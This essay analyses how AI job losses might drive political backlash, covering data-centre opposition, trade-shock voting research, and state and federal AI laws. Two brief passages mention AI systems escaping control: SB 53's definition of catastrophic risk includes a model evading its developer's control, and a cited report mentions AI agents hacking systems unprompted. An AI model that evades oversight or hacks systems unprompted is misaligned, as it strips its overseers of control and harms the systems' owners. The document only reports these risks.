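Some places have both data centres and many office jobs exposed to AI. Loudoun County, Virginia, has more data centres than any other American county and is also the richest, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The data center panic is winning while China cheers* (2026). It is part of the Washington area, which is highly exposed. San Marcos, which in June became the first Texas city to impose a data centre moratorium, is in the Austin metropolitan area, which is also among the most exposed.

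Developers now have less reason to build near offices. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) finds that companies once placed data centres close to users but now build AI facilities in large clusters. Developers mainly need large amounts of electricity quickly, and many find it in farming counties or old industrial towns. Clark and Halsey describe developers converting former paper mills, aluminium smelters and glass factories.

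Opposition to data centres gives rural politicians a reason to confront AI companies even where AI threatens relatively few jobs. But politicians can satisfy voters who oppose a data centre by moving it or lowering their utility bills, neither of which helps a programmer in Seattle who loses work to AI.

### When refusals reduce computing capacity

A refused data centre reduces total computing capacity only if the developer cannot build an equivalent one elsewhere. A simple model shows when that happens:

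*capacity built = the smaller of D and (1 − r) × S*

- D is the capacity that companies have the money and chips to build.
- S is the capacity that all suitable sites could power.
- r is the share of S that local or state refusals remove.

If companies wanted to build 60 gigawatts of data centres and suitable sites could power 100, refusals could remove up to 40% of the sites' capacity without reducing the total built, because the companies would build elsewhere. If the sites could power only 70 gigawatts, refusals would reduce the total once they removed more than about 14%. Opposition therefore has more effect when electricity is already scarce.

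Electricity is now scarce, and Clark and Halsey argue that ageing grids and connection delays threaten data centre construction far more than opposition from residents does. They may be right about the two causes taken separately, but a power shortage also makes each refusal more costly for developers. However, a grid often serves many towns, so when one town rejects a project, the electricity that project would have used may become available to another in the next county.

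Opposition has held up large sums of data centre investment, but the totals are hard to interpret. *The Infrastructure Equation* (2026) cites an estimate by the tracking group Data Center Watch that opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects in the second quarter of 2025. This figure combines cancelled and delayed projects, and some of them might not have gone ahead even without opposition. Pennsylvania's order describes most proposals there as speculative. More than 100 facilities had reportedly been proposed in the state, but its environmental department had received permit applications for only 20.

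There is also evidence that computing can move a long way. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) models data centres worldwide and finds that even with better energy planning, 10% to 15% of capacity would be waiting for grid connections in 2030. If companies moved this delayed capacity to regions with more power and sent the work there over fibre-optic cables, more than 95% of it could open by then. Requiring a response within 50 milliseconds instead of 100 would make little difference. The study does not limit cable capacity, and the delays it analyses come from energy supply bottlenecks, not local refusals. Its results apply less well if opposition spreads to the places that would receive the projects.

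So far, refusals by individual towns have probably moved more capacity than they have eliminated. Limits in states with plenty of power and land, such as Texas, are more likely to reduce the total, especially if several states act at once. Companies could then build abroad. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* reports substantially more public support there, though ITIF is a think tank that favours the build-out. Moving also takes time, so if a one-gigawatt project opens a year late in another state, that computing power is unavailable for a year, even if the final total is the same.

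If opposition to data centres causes a shortage of computing capacity, frontier AI may be among the last uses affected. Training a model does not require computers near its users, and the leading developers can outbid most other customers for scarce capacity. Prices would then rise first for ordinary businesses that use AI to process invoices or answer customers. Opposition could therefore slow the displacement of office workers more than it slows the development of the most capable models. The reverse could happen if developers needed the income from those businesses and cut back on training to keep serving them.

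### A loop that could slow displacement

If people fight data centres because AI is taking jobs, and the resulting shortage of computing makes AI more expensive, employers will automate less. Fewer people then lose work, and the opposition eases. This stabilising loop would give workers more time to adjust.

The effect of scarcer computing on jobs depends on how much cheaper AI is than the worker. Suppose a clerk costs an employer $30 an hour and AI can do the same work for $3. Doubling the price of computing raises the cost of AI to $6, and the clerk is still at risk. If a more complicated job, whose worker also costs $30, needs $20 of computing an hour, doubling the price raises the cost of AI to $40, and the employer keeps the worker. Scarcity therefore mainly protects jobs where AI is only a little cheaper than the worker. More efficient models or chips could cancel out the price rise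 and remove that protection.

The loop is also slow because large data centres take years to plan and build. The projects that voters rejected in November 2026 would mostly have added capacity later in the decade. Meanwhile, employers can keep automating with existing computers.

A more basic problem is that the first link, from job displacement to opposition, is weak. People mostly oppose data centres because of how the buildings affect their surroundings. In the current feedback loop, more building causes more local harm, which increases opposition and then reduces building. Any slowing of job displacement is a side effect, and rising unemployment among office workers would not automatically increase opposition.

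Companies could weaken that loop without protecting anyone's job by paying for new power plants, using less water and compensating residents. When the National Security Institute asked people who did not support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate would change their minds, the median answer was $10,000. Paying that to every resident of a median-sized county would cost about $240 million. Answers to hypothetical offers are unreliable, and 22% would want more than $1 million or refuse any amount. But half would accept $10,000 or less, which a large developer might be able to afford, and the developer could then build a data centre whose computers replace workers elsewhere.

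## How legislators respond to losses in their districts

Opponents of a data centre may need to persuade only a county board, but a national response to job losses requires votes in Congress. The same number of angry voters can change several congressional seats or none, depending on where they live.

### From votes to seats

Suppose a district has 300,000 voters in a two-party race, and job losses lead 9,000 of them to switch from the party that holds the seat to its opponent. The incumbent party's share of the vote falls by three points. It keeps the seat if its share drops from 70% to 67%, but loses it if its share drops from 52% to 49%.

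| Districts | Holder's share before | Holder's share after | Voters who switch | Seats that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten safe ones | 70% | 67% | 90,000 | 0 |
| Four close ones | 52% | 49% | 36,000 | 4 |

The safe districts have two and a half times as many voters who switch as the close ones, but none of the safe seats changes hands. An incumbent in a safe district would lose only if more than a fifth of the voters switched.

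Most of the highly exposed places that Muro and colleagues mapped resemble the ten safe districts, though Arizona and Georgia are swing states. If half of a state's voters live in its largest metropolitan area and 3% of them switch parties, the statewide vote shifts by 1.5 points. In a close presidential race, that shift could decide who wins all of the state's electoral votes.

The Senate further reduces the influence of places exposed to AI job displacement. California has high exposure and about 39 million people, but it elects two senators, the same number as Wyoming, which has low exposure and about 600,000 people.

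Districts with safe seats can still influence policy when their party is in power. Rickard (2020), in *Economic Geography, Politics, and Policy*, describes Grossman and Helpman's model of a country with three districts, each with its own industry. A party that represents all three sets tariffs at zero because that is best for the whole country. A party that represents only two uses tariffs to shift income to them from the third. The model is very simplified, and Rickard points out that few industries fit inside one district. But it suggests that AI-exposed cities would have much more influence over a Democratic Congress than over a Republican one, even if none of their seats were competitive.

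### Primaries, donors, states and cities

In a safe district, the primary is often the only competitive election, and far fewer people vote in it than in the general election. If 60,000 people vote in the Democratic primary and all 9,000 discontented voters are among them, they make up 15% of the electorate, compared with 3% in the general election. A challenger who promised to restrict AI could then threaten a member of Congress who was safe in November. However, the China shock provides little evidence for this effect, since incumbents in districts more exposed to Chinese imports were no more likely to face a primary challenge.

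People in safe districts can donate to candidates in close races elsewhere, as a Manhattan lawyer who is angry about AI might do for a candidate in Arizona. Import competition increased donations from the districts exposed to it, most clearly from liberal donors. But some of the places most exposed to AI, such as San Francisco, are also home to people whose wealth depends on AI companies, so higher donations from these cities would not necessarily go to opponents of AI.

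State governments may be the most promising route. Rickard suggests that they may be especially responsive to economic groups concentrated in their region. Office workers make up a larger share of the electorate in exposed states such as Massachusetts than nationally. Governors can also act quickly, as several did when opinion turned against data centres. However, employers can move work to another state, and a governor who drives away AI companies loses the taxes they pay.

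Big-city mayors have fewer powers. They can decide how their own departments use AI, negotiate with public-sector unions and pay for retraining, but they can't stop a local bank from using AI to process its loans. They probably have the most influence as advocates, since a mayor can speak for a city's affected workers when its members of Congress are in the minority.

### Votes on trade bills

Legislators can also respond without losing their seats. *How legislators respond to localized economic shocks* (Feigenbaum and Hall, 2015) examined votes in the US House of Representatives from 1990 to 2010. Members whose districts faced more Chinese import competition cast more protectionist votes on trade bills, but their voting on all other bills did not change.

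The same shocks had no effect on whether incumbents won re-election, whether they faced a primary challenge or which party controlled the district. Feigenbaum and Hall suggest that members avoided punishment from voters by changing their position on trade. The effect on trade votes was strongest where incumbents were most at risk, which fits this explanation. Voters may therefore have influenced how members voted on trade even though the shocks did not change election outcomes.

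Voting against trade agreements may later have stopped satisfying voters, possibly because it does not reopen factories. Exposed districts became more likely to elect Republicans from 2010 onwards, but the voting study ends that year.

Legislators may also have responded on foreign policy. *From Tiananmen to outsourcing*, a study of congressional voting on China, found that legislators from hard-hit districts took positions hostile to the country. If some of those votes were not about trade, they would be an exception to Feigenbaum and Hall's result, but too few to show up in an average over all non-trade bills.

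For AI, how narrowly legislators' votes changed matters more than which way they changed. Members from districts that lose office jobs might vote for a tax on automation or against a subsidy for data centres, and otherwise vote as before. Any change in their votes on frontier safety rules would depend on whether constituents connected those rules with jobs as readily as they connected trade bills with foreign competition.

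### Why concentrated industries can win protection

Researchers have long disagreed about whether having all its workers in one area helps an industry politically. Workers and firms that are close together can organise more easily, but they may have only a few representatives in the legislature. Marc Busch and Eric Reinhardt tried to resolve this in *Industrial Location and Protection* (1999), a study of American non-tariff barriers such as import quotas. They distinguished physical closeness from spread across electoral districts, and found that physically concentrated industries were more likely to win protection. In later work they measured how far an industry's employees were from its geographical midpoint. Rickard notes that this measure needs so much data that it exists only for the United States and Britain.

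An industry can be small without being geographically concentrated. Rickard contrasts steel, whose American workers are mostly in three states, with ready-mixed concrete, which employed 99,800 people across the country in 2018. In France, the audiovisual industry is in and around Paris and receives about €1 billion a year in subsidies. Makers of film equipment are split between Grenoble and Normandy and get far less. Rickard argues that no single French legislator could claim credit for helping them.

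Electoral rules affect how much a group gains from being geographically concentrated. Rickard finds that politicians have the most reason to help concentrated groups under plurality rules, where the candidate with the most votes wins the district. Under proportional representation, parties gain from votes anywhere and have more reason to help groups that are spread out. After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States spent $80 billion rescuing two Detroit carmakers. Sweden, which uses proportional representation, refused to rescue Saab, although 90% of its employees lived in one town. These are only two cases, and the countries and companies differed in many other ways. Rickard's argument also explains why earlier studies, which mostly ignored geography, disagreed about which electoral system favours narrow interests.

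By this logic, clerical workers, the American workers most likely to struggle after losing their jobs to AI, are unlikely to win special help. They make up a similar share of the workforce almost everywhere, so no member of Congress has much more reason than the others to champion them. They might do better in Sweden or Austria, where a party can gather their votes from the whole country. Programmers are more geographically concentrated, but mostly in places where the general election is not close.

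Bown, Conconi and colleagues argue in *Politically Motivated Trade Protection* that the electoral college leads presidents to protect industries that are important in swing states, at the expense of other industries in the same supply chains. Their example is George W. Bush's restrictions on imported steel, which they say he introduced to win votes in Ohio and Pennsylvania. An AI equivalent would have to help workers in Phoenix or Atlanta, which are in swing states, more than those in Seattle.

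Concentration also changes how voters interpret a loss. In *Geography of Grievance*, Kim and Pelc (2026) study American "industrial hubs", industries highly concentrated in one region and uncommon elsewhere, such as furniture making in Martinsville, Virginia. Job losses in hubs were associated with greater support for Republican candidates, while equal losses in other industries were not. In 2016, losses outside the hubs were associated with greater support for Democrats.

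Kim and Pelc surveyed more than 7,300 Americans to find out why. People who lived near hubs had more friends from high school working in their own industry, and people with such networks were more likely to think politicians should prevent layoffs. Job losses in a hub also made residents, including those who worked in other industries, feel that their region had lost standing relative to the rest of the country. Most of this evidence is correlational, so it can't establish that the friendships cause the political views.

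Seattle's software industry is concentrated and distinctive enough to resemble a hub, but many of its workers grew up elsewhere and may not share the ties that made the loss of furniture jobs feel like an attack on a whole community. Office clerks are not concentrated in a hub, so if the same pattern held for AI, their losses would be more likely to produce demands for a better safety net than a movement to bring the old jobs back.

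### Tariffs that did not bring back jobs

In 2018 and 2019, the first Trump administration raised average tariffs on Chinese goods from 3.1% to 21.0%, a very visible form of help for places that had lost factory jobs. China raised its average tariffs on American goods from 8.0% to 21.8%. *Help for the Heartland* (Autor, Beck and colleagues, 2026) tracks employment in 722 commuting zones through the end of 2023 and votes in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections.

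They first calculated how much protection each industry received:

*Pᵢ = 100 × hᵢ × Σₖ sᵢₖ × Δln(1 + τᵢₖ)*

- Pᵢ is the protection that industry i received.
- hᵢ is the share of the industry's output that it sells in the United States.
- sᵢₖ is the share of American spending on the industry's goods that goes to imports from country k.
- τᵢₖ is the tariff on those imports, and Δln(1 + τᵢₖ) is the change in the logarithm of one plus the tariff.

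Suppose an industry sells 80% of its output at home, a quarter of American spending on its goods goes to Chinese products, and the tariff on those products rises from zero to 25%. The logarithm of one plus the tariff rate rises by 0.223, so the industry's protection is 100 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.223, or about 4.46. If 2% of a commuting zone's workers are in that industry and no other local industry is protected, the zone's exposure is 0.089, which is above average.

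The study's estimates imply that this zone's employment rate would be 0.12 percentage points higher by 2023, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. Trump's share of the two-party vote would be about 1.1 points higher. Average effects across zones show a similar contrast:

| Policy | Effect on employment rate, 2018–2023 | Effect on Trump's vote share, 2020 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| American import tariffs | +0.07 points | +0.81 points |
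| Foreign retaliation | −0.01 points | −0.07 points |
| Farm subsidies | Under +0.01 points | +0.04 points |

Based on the published standard error, the estimated effect of import tariffs on the vote ranges from about 0.1 to 1.5 points. Retaliation reduced employment at first, especially in farming, but this effect had faded by 2023.

The tariffs raised sales in protected industries, but Autor and colleagues attribute at least half of the increase to higher prices. Firms also increased spending on machinery considerably more than they increased payrolls. In the first two years, protection raised annual income in the average zone by $157 per person, about two-thirds of it from capital rather than wages, but these gains had faded by 2023.

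By these estimates, the tariffs, retaliation and subsidies together raised Trump's 2024 vote share by 0.77 points nationally, but by 1.41 points in Wisconsin and 1.00 points in Michigan. Without them, he would have lost both states. He would still have won the election, but by only about 4,000 votes in Pennsylvania, the state that would have decided it.

Other studies found that the Republicans lost seats in the 2018 midterm elections because of retaliatory tariffs, and one found that retaliation offset most of the party's gains from import tariffs in 2020. Autor and colleagues attribute the differences from their own results partly to the elections studied and partly to their more detailed industry data. An earlier version of their paper (Autor, Beck and colleagues, 2024) reported that places protected by tariffs also became more likely to elect Republicans to Congress.

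### Whether voters rewarded the stance

Autor and colleagues conclude that voters were rewarding Trump for confronting China, since there was no local gain in jobs. They considered whether people in protected places mistakenly believed that they had gained. In annual surveys, these residents were no more likely than others to say that their household income had risen. People in protected states also didn't search for "tariffs" on Google more often, so they do not seem to have been unusually aware of the policy.

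A national poll from August 2019 also supports this interpretation, because many Republican voters supported the tariffs while believing that they were costly. Among Republicans, 80% supported the tariffs and 86% thought it necessary to confront China over trade. Yet 60% accepted that American consumers were paying for the tariffs, and 37% thought the tariffs hurt the United States more than China.

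Local interests still mattered. In October 2019, support for the tariffs was about 1.2 points higher in a commuting zone at the 75th percentile of protection than in one at the 25th, after accounting for how each had voted in 2016. Support seemed lower where retaliation was greater, although that estimate is imprecise. This pattern is hard to explain if people cared only about standing up to China.

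Trump gained 1.07 points in zones where the China shock had been more severe, those with above-median exposure to Chinese imports in the 2000s, compared with 0.46 points elsewhere. Autor and colleagues take this as evidence that voters in the hardest-hit places valued the confrontation most.

Trump gained most in the zones hit hardest by the China shock, but those zones also received more protection. Their average tariff exposure was 0.075, compared with 0.032 elsewhere, or 2.3 times as much, and their gain for Trump was also 2.3 times as large. The difference in tariff exposure is therefore enough to explain the difference in Trump's gains, and the two groups of zones seem to have responded about equally to a given amount of protection.

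There is strong evidence that the tariffs produced no real gain in jobs, but weaker evidence that voters perceived none. Someone whose own income had not risen could still have believed that the tariffs saved a local factory or would bring work back later, and the surveys did not ask about either belief. Voters may have rewarded politicians for promising local help as well as for opposing China, and politicians would benefit from either without creating any jobs.

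### What compensation does to votes

Governments can also pay people who lose their jobs. In *Costly Jobs*, Margalit (2011) matched American layoffs to changes in the vote for the sitting president's party, using applications to the federal Trade Adjustment Assistance program. Voters reacted much more strongly to jobs lost to foreign competition than to other job losses. Between 2000 and 2004, this reaction was weaker in places where the government had approved more of the affected workers for training and income support.

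The publisher's summary of Margalit's article, *Punishing Presidents at the polls could be on the increase* (2011), estimates that Bush lost one vote in 2004 for every 7.1 jobs lost to foreign competition, or about 180,000 votes. Bush would have lost about 140 votes in a county that lost 1,000 such jobs. Good Authority, a political science site, quotes passages of the article that put the effect at only 0.2 percentage points nationally but more than 4 points in the hardest-hit counties. In Wisconsin, the effect was larger than the swing needed to change the result.

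Later studies mostly find that aid reduces the backlash. Ritchie and You's *Trump and trade* found that places that received more assistance supported Trump less in 2016. Kim and Pelc's earlier *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection* found that counties with a history of successful applications for assistance demanded protection from imports less often, even within the steel industry. But places that obtain federal aid may also have better-organised unions or more trust in government, either of which could affect votes.

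*Bureaucratic Constraints on Supporting International Integration* (Balcazar and Lee, 2025) largely avoids this problem because the Department of Labor assigned applications to investigators almost at random, and some investigators were habitually slower than others. The law required a decision within 40 days, but in 2009 the average was 153. Counties whose applications went to slow investigators voted more for Trump in 2016. The effect was larger where unions were more active, presumably because more people heard about the delays. These results are good evidence that late help is politically damaging, but less direct evidence that prompt help wins votes.

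Surveys of individual voters give less support to the idea that job losses change votes. Hertling and Bisbee (2023), in *Free Trade Attitudes and the Vote*, used surveys of the same 5,900 Americans in 2011, 2016 and 2020. People living near more trade-related layoffs became more protectionist, but this had little or no connection with how they voted for president. Hertling and Bisbee think party loyalty matters more. The county results could still be right, because a one-point shift can decide an election but be hard to detect among 5,900 people. Layoffs may also affect who turns out, which a study of vote choice would miss.

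Legislators can also use compensation to protect the policy that caused the losses. *Compensating the losers*, a study of votes in Congress from 1980 to 2004, found that pro-trade legislators were more likely to support spending on adjustment assistance if they represented more exporters. These legislators had a reason to buy off opposition to trade. Legislators who want AI to spread quickly could support aid for displaced office workers for the same reason.

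That aid would be difficult to design. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which ended in July 2022, required investigators to establish whether trade had caused each group of layoffs. It would often be harder to establish that AI caused a layoff, and graduates who were never hired would have no layoff to report. Extending ordinary unemployment insurance would remove the need to show that AI caused a job loss, but many graduates would still not qualify. Under either approach, slow payments could worsen the political backlash.

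### A visible measure against AI

The tariffs suggest that a politician could gain votes from a prominent measure against AI even if it did nothing for displaced workers. A bill in Congress when Margalit's study appeared would have required American companies to tell customers when they were transferring a call abroad, and to pay a fee for each call. An AI version could require companies to tell customers when they were talking to a chatbot, and to pay a dollar for each call. Every caller would notice the disclosure, but if the chatbot saved a company five dollars a call, the company would still save four after the fee and have little reason to rehire its staff.

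The comparison with tariffs is weak in several ways, the most important being that AI job losses have no foreign opponent. Margalit suggests that presidents lose votes over offshoring because voters can blame another country, a recognised "villain". At the rate found for foreign competition, a president's party would lose about 210,000 votes if 1.5 million jobs were lost to AI. The real number would probably be lower, because voters reacted less when the cause was domestic. Voters might blame technology executives instead, but many also use and like their products.

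Tariffs also protected specific industries in specific places, so workers in a Michigan steel town could see that a steel tariff was meant for them. A national rule on AI would apply to every office in the country, so residents of any one town would have no special reason to be grateful for it. The rule would also divide the places it was meant to help. Steelmakers and steelworkers both wanted the tariff, but local employers that save money with AI would oppose the rule.

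Trump's tariffs followed nearly two decades of factory losses, and they happened to favour industries in states that decide presidential elections. AI has not yet caused comparable losses, and a measure that pleased voters in San Francisco and Manhattan would win few electoral votes. Politicians who want to gain from opposing AI may therefore target voters in Wisconsin or Pennsylvania. Those voters' jobs are only moderately exposed to AI, and their complaints may be about electricity bills rather than lost office work.

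## What a jobs backlash would do to AI regulation and safety work

Politicians who want to win votes by opposing AI can choose among very different laws, and most laws that respond to job losses would do little to change frontier models. In 2025 and 2026, California, New York and Illinois passed laws on severe risks from frontier AI. New York and Connecticut also began to require employers to disclose when AI contributes to a mass layoff, and California passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027. Worry about jobs plainly motivated the layoff rules, but there is little sign that it motivated the rules on severe risks.

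### Four possible effects

| Effect of a jobs backlash | How it would work | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Joint passage | Anger over jobs supplies votes for frontier safety rules | Sponsors mention jobs, unions back safety bills, and stricter bills start to pass |
| Crowding out | Labour measures use up legislators' time and money | Safety bills stall while labour bills advance |
| Slower deployment | Governments limit the use of AI or the building of data centres | Employers automate less, or developers have less income or computing power |
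| Counter-move | AI companies and their allies seek pre-emption, or offer money or promises in place of rules | Federal overrides or voluntary deals soon after states act on jobs |

Several of these could happen at once. The record of 2025 and 2026 is an imperfect test, because AI had caused few visible layoffs by then. It mostly shows how legislators respond to worry about job losses, and they might respond differently to the losses themselves.

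### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) gives the definition: a model must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

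- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

A model that put a million people out of work would not meet this definition.

Illinois and New York followed the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the New York rules, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists the penalties and start dates for Illinois's SB 315.

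| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 (audits from 2028) |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

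Supporters in California and Illinois based their arguments mainly on severe risks. *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, promotes his bill, SB 53, as a law on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers. The California Legislature's findings in *California SB 53* (2025) concern threats to public safety. The announcement from the Governor of California (2025) mentions jobs, but only the hundreds of thousands that Google, Apple and Nvidia have created.

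*Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports similar arguments in Illinois. Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, cited what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting and an attack on a water utility. Governor JB Pritzker warned that companies could push costs "onto ordinary people", which could include lost work but could equally mean almost any other harm.

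Labour organisations supported California's SB 53, alongside AI safety groups and Anthropic. The law also gives labour organisations three of the 14 seats on a body that will plan a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing. This is the best evidence that labour and AI safety groups can pass legislation together, but the bill probably didn't need labour's support. An earlier version passed the California Senate by 37 to 0. In Illinois, SB 315 passed the House unanimously and only five senators opposed it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported that bill.

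Extra votes from a jobs backlash would matter more for strict bills than for modest ones. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that modest state bills that mirrored industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Legislators then took up a narrower bill, SB 53, and met objections to it by removing a requirement for independent audits and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. If anger over jobs were strengthening safety rules, provisions such as mandatory audits and larger fines should start to pass over developers' objections. Illinois did adopt an audit requirement despite doubts from TechNet, an industry group, but two of the leading developers had already accepted audits.

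### The federal order on early access

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on federal reviews of new frontier models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains that developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its release, and that the order states it does not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of a model at the government's request.

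These steps affected frontier developers far more directly than the state laws had, and the stated concern was security. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) calls the June measure an order on AI security. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, concluded from the Anthropic episode that the government needs a transparent, lawful way to handle national security risks. A government can evidently intervene in frontier AI without pressure from displaced workers.

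Safety proposals also had other sources of momentum. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reported in September that public discussion of AI safety had grown after warnings from the industry and reports of AI agents hacking systems unprompted. So even if safety bills advance as job worries grow, the worries may not be the cause.

### The fight over pre-emption

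The most developed counter-move is pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Trahan recounts that in 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The White House then tried to add the ban to a defence bill and, when that failed, ordered the Justice Department to challenge states that had passed AI protections.

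In June 2026, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which offered federal safety rules in exchange for a narrower override of state laws. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), large developers would have to publish frameworks much like California's, with fines of up to $1 million a day. For three years, states could not enforce their own laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but they could still regulate how people use AI. By September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger version that would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

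The June draft was a direct attempt to pass workforce provisions and AI regulation together. It still drew opposition from labour groups, as well as from industry and civil society, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Safety groups objected to the override of state law. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said it would turn the current minimum for state laws into a federal maximum. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far, but wanted narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers before Congress passed anything.

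Anger over jobs does not seem to have motivated supporters of pre-emption. Their campaign began in 2025, before most of the labour measures existed, and the state laws in dispute in June 2026 dealt with model safety, training data and the labelling of AI-generated content. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI defended state laws by citing child safety and consumer protection.

Pre-emption on the June terms could still mean that a later jobs backlash produces state labour laws rather than safety laws, even if voters were equally worried about severe risks. State legislators could no longer regulate the development of models, but they could pass laws on layoffs, hiring and surveillance at work, because those concern the use of AI. The federal rules would have to be strong enough to make up for the state safety laws they replaced.

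*To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta* (Perriello, 2026) compares blocking state AI laws to the 1994 trade agreement. Tom Perriello, who was running for Congress, had planned to open his campaign with the cost of living, but voters raised AI at every event in the first week. He sees a deep divide between how ordinary people and the powerful think about AI. Protectionist voters began to leave the Democratic Party during the debate over NAFTA, before the factories closed, so a party that blocked state AI laws might also lose voters before AI had taken many jobs.

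The parallel is weaker in two respects. NAFTA itself exposed particular industries to competition, whereas the June draft would not make it any easier for an employer to replace a clerk. Voters could also identify NAFTA with a Democratic president, whereas the June draft had sponsors from both parties, even though the Trump administration has pushed hardest for pre-emption. Hardly any voters in 2026 chose AI as their main issue, and a voter who loses a job to AI in 2029 may never have heard of pre-emption. A politician could still link the job loss to pre-emption for them, as Perriello was trying to do.

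Voluntary promises could also substitute for rules. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) describes an accord that technology executives signed at the White House on 29 September. It relies on company safeguards, outside audits and oversight by boards of directors, and creates no regulator. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, circulated some of the language. The accord fits the pattern of a counter-move, though it responds to pressure over safety more than over jobs. Franzen notes that it leaves room for later legislation, but the Democrats who won both chambers of Congress in November have no single AI plan to replace it.

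### Making employers report AI layoffs

Labour measures have advanced furthest where they require only disclosure. Three states have added AI to the notices that employers must file before mass layoffs (Giella 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). New York made the change in 2025, and Connecticut's rule took effect in October 2026. California's SB 951, which Newsom signed in September, starts in July 2027 and also requires the state to publish quarterly totals and study AI's effects on hiring. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill, so worry about jobs clearly helped produce this law.

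The information may not be very useful. No New York employer had cited AI in a layoff notice by December 2026. Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that counts job cuts, found that employers across the country had blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts so far that year, or 21% of the total. If one in twenty of those cuts were in New York, about 7,100 could have required a notice. Some layoffs are too small to require one, but executives may also be more willing to cite AI to investors than to the state. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

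Layoff notices also don't count graduates who never get hired. New York's AI Labor Information Act would require private employers to report more broadly on how AI affects their workforce. Senator Michelle Hinchey's office urged the governor to sign it in August (*Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). In Congress, Democratic Senator Mark Warner and Republican Senator Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and a House version followed in June 2026. Under the legislation, companies and federal agencies would report AI layoffs to the Labor Department. Sara Jacobs, a House sponsor, expects the data to cover changes in hiring and retraining too.

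Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that experts think the biggest change may be to people's tasks, rather than mass unemployment. Even a broad reporting law could fail to capture changes to tasks, because an employer may not see a changed job as something to report.

### Taxes, benefits and retraining

Members of Congress have also proposed new taxes on AI and more help for displaced workers. Roll Call describes the bills from Senators Mark Kelly and Bernie Sanders. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) covers a House tax bill and several retraining proposals. *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (CBS News, 2026) covers Senator Ron Wyden's bill on unemployment benefits.

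| Proposal | Main provisions | Status when last reported |
|---|---|---|
| House token tax | Tax on major AI companies that rises with unemployment and funds jobs in construction and care | Introduced, summer 2026 |
| Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Taxes on digital advertising, AI use and excess profits; unemployment benefits of at least 75% of wages for 26 weeks | Introduced September 2026, no co-sponsors |
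| Sanders's sovereign wealth fund | One-time tax, paid in shares, that gives the government half of large AI companies | Introduced June 2026, no co-sponsors by September |
| Wyden's benefits bill | Doubles unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps | Introduced October 2026 |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Better tracking of AI layoffs and a study of rapid retraining | Introduced by two Republicans and two Democrats |
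| Gottheimer–Lawler tax credit | Covers 30% of AI-training costs, up to $2,500 per employee a year | Introduced by a Democrat and a Republican |

Senator Mark Kelly's bill has the clearest labour backing. His office's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) quotes the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers in its favour. But the bills Republicans have joined deal with data and training, and the proposals for large taxes have come from Democrats and Sanders, an independent.

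The House bill would tax either the value of tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, or AI companies' revenue, whichever raised more. While unemployment is at or below 5%, as it was in November 2026, the rates would be 2% on tokens and 3% on revenue. Taxes this low would save very few jobs. Even if the developer passed on a 3% tax in full, it would keep a clerk who costs $30 an hour in work only if AI cost at least $29.13 an hour before the tax. Higher rates would protect more jobs, but they would take effect only after unemployment had risen, when many employers had already automated.

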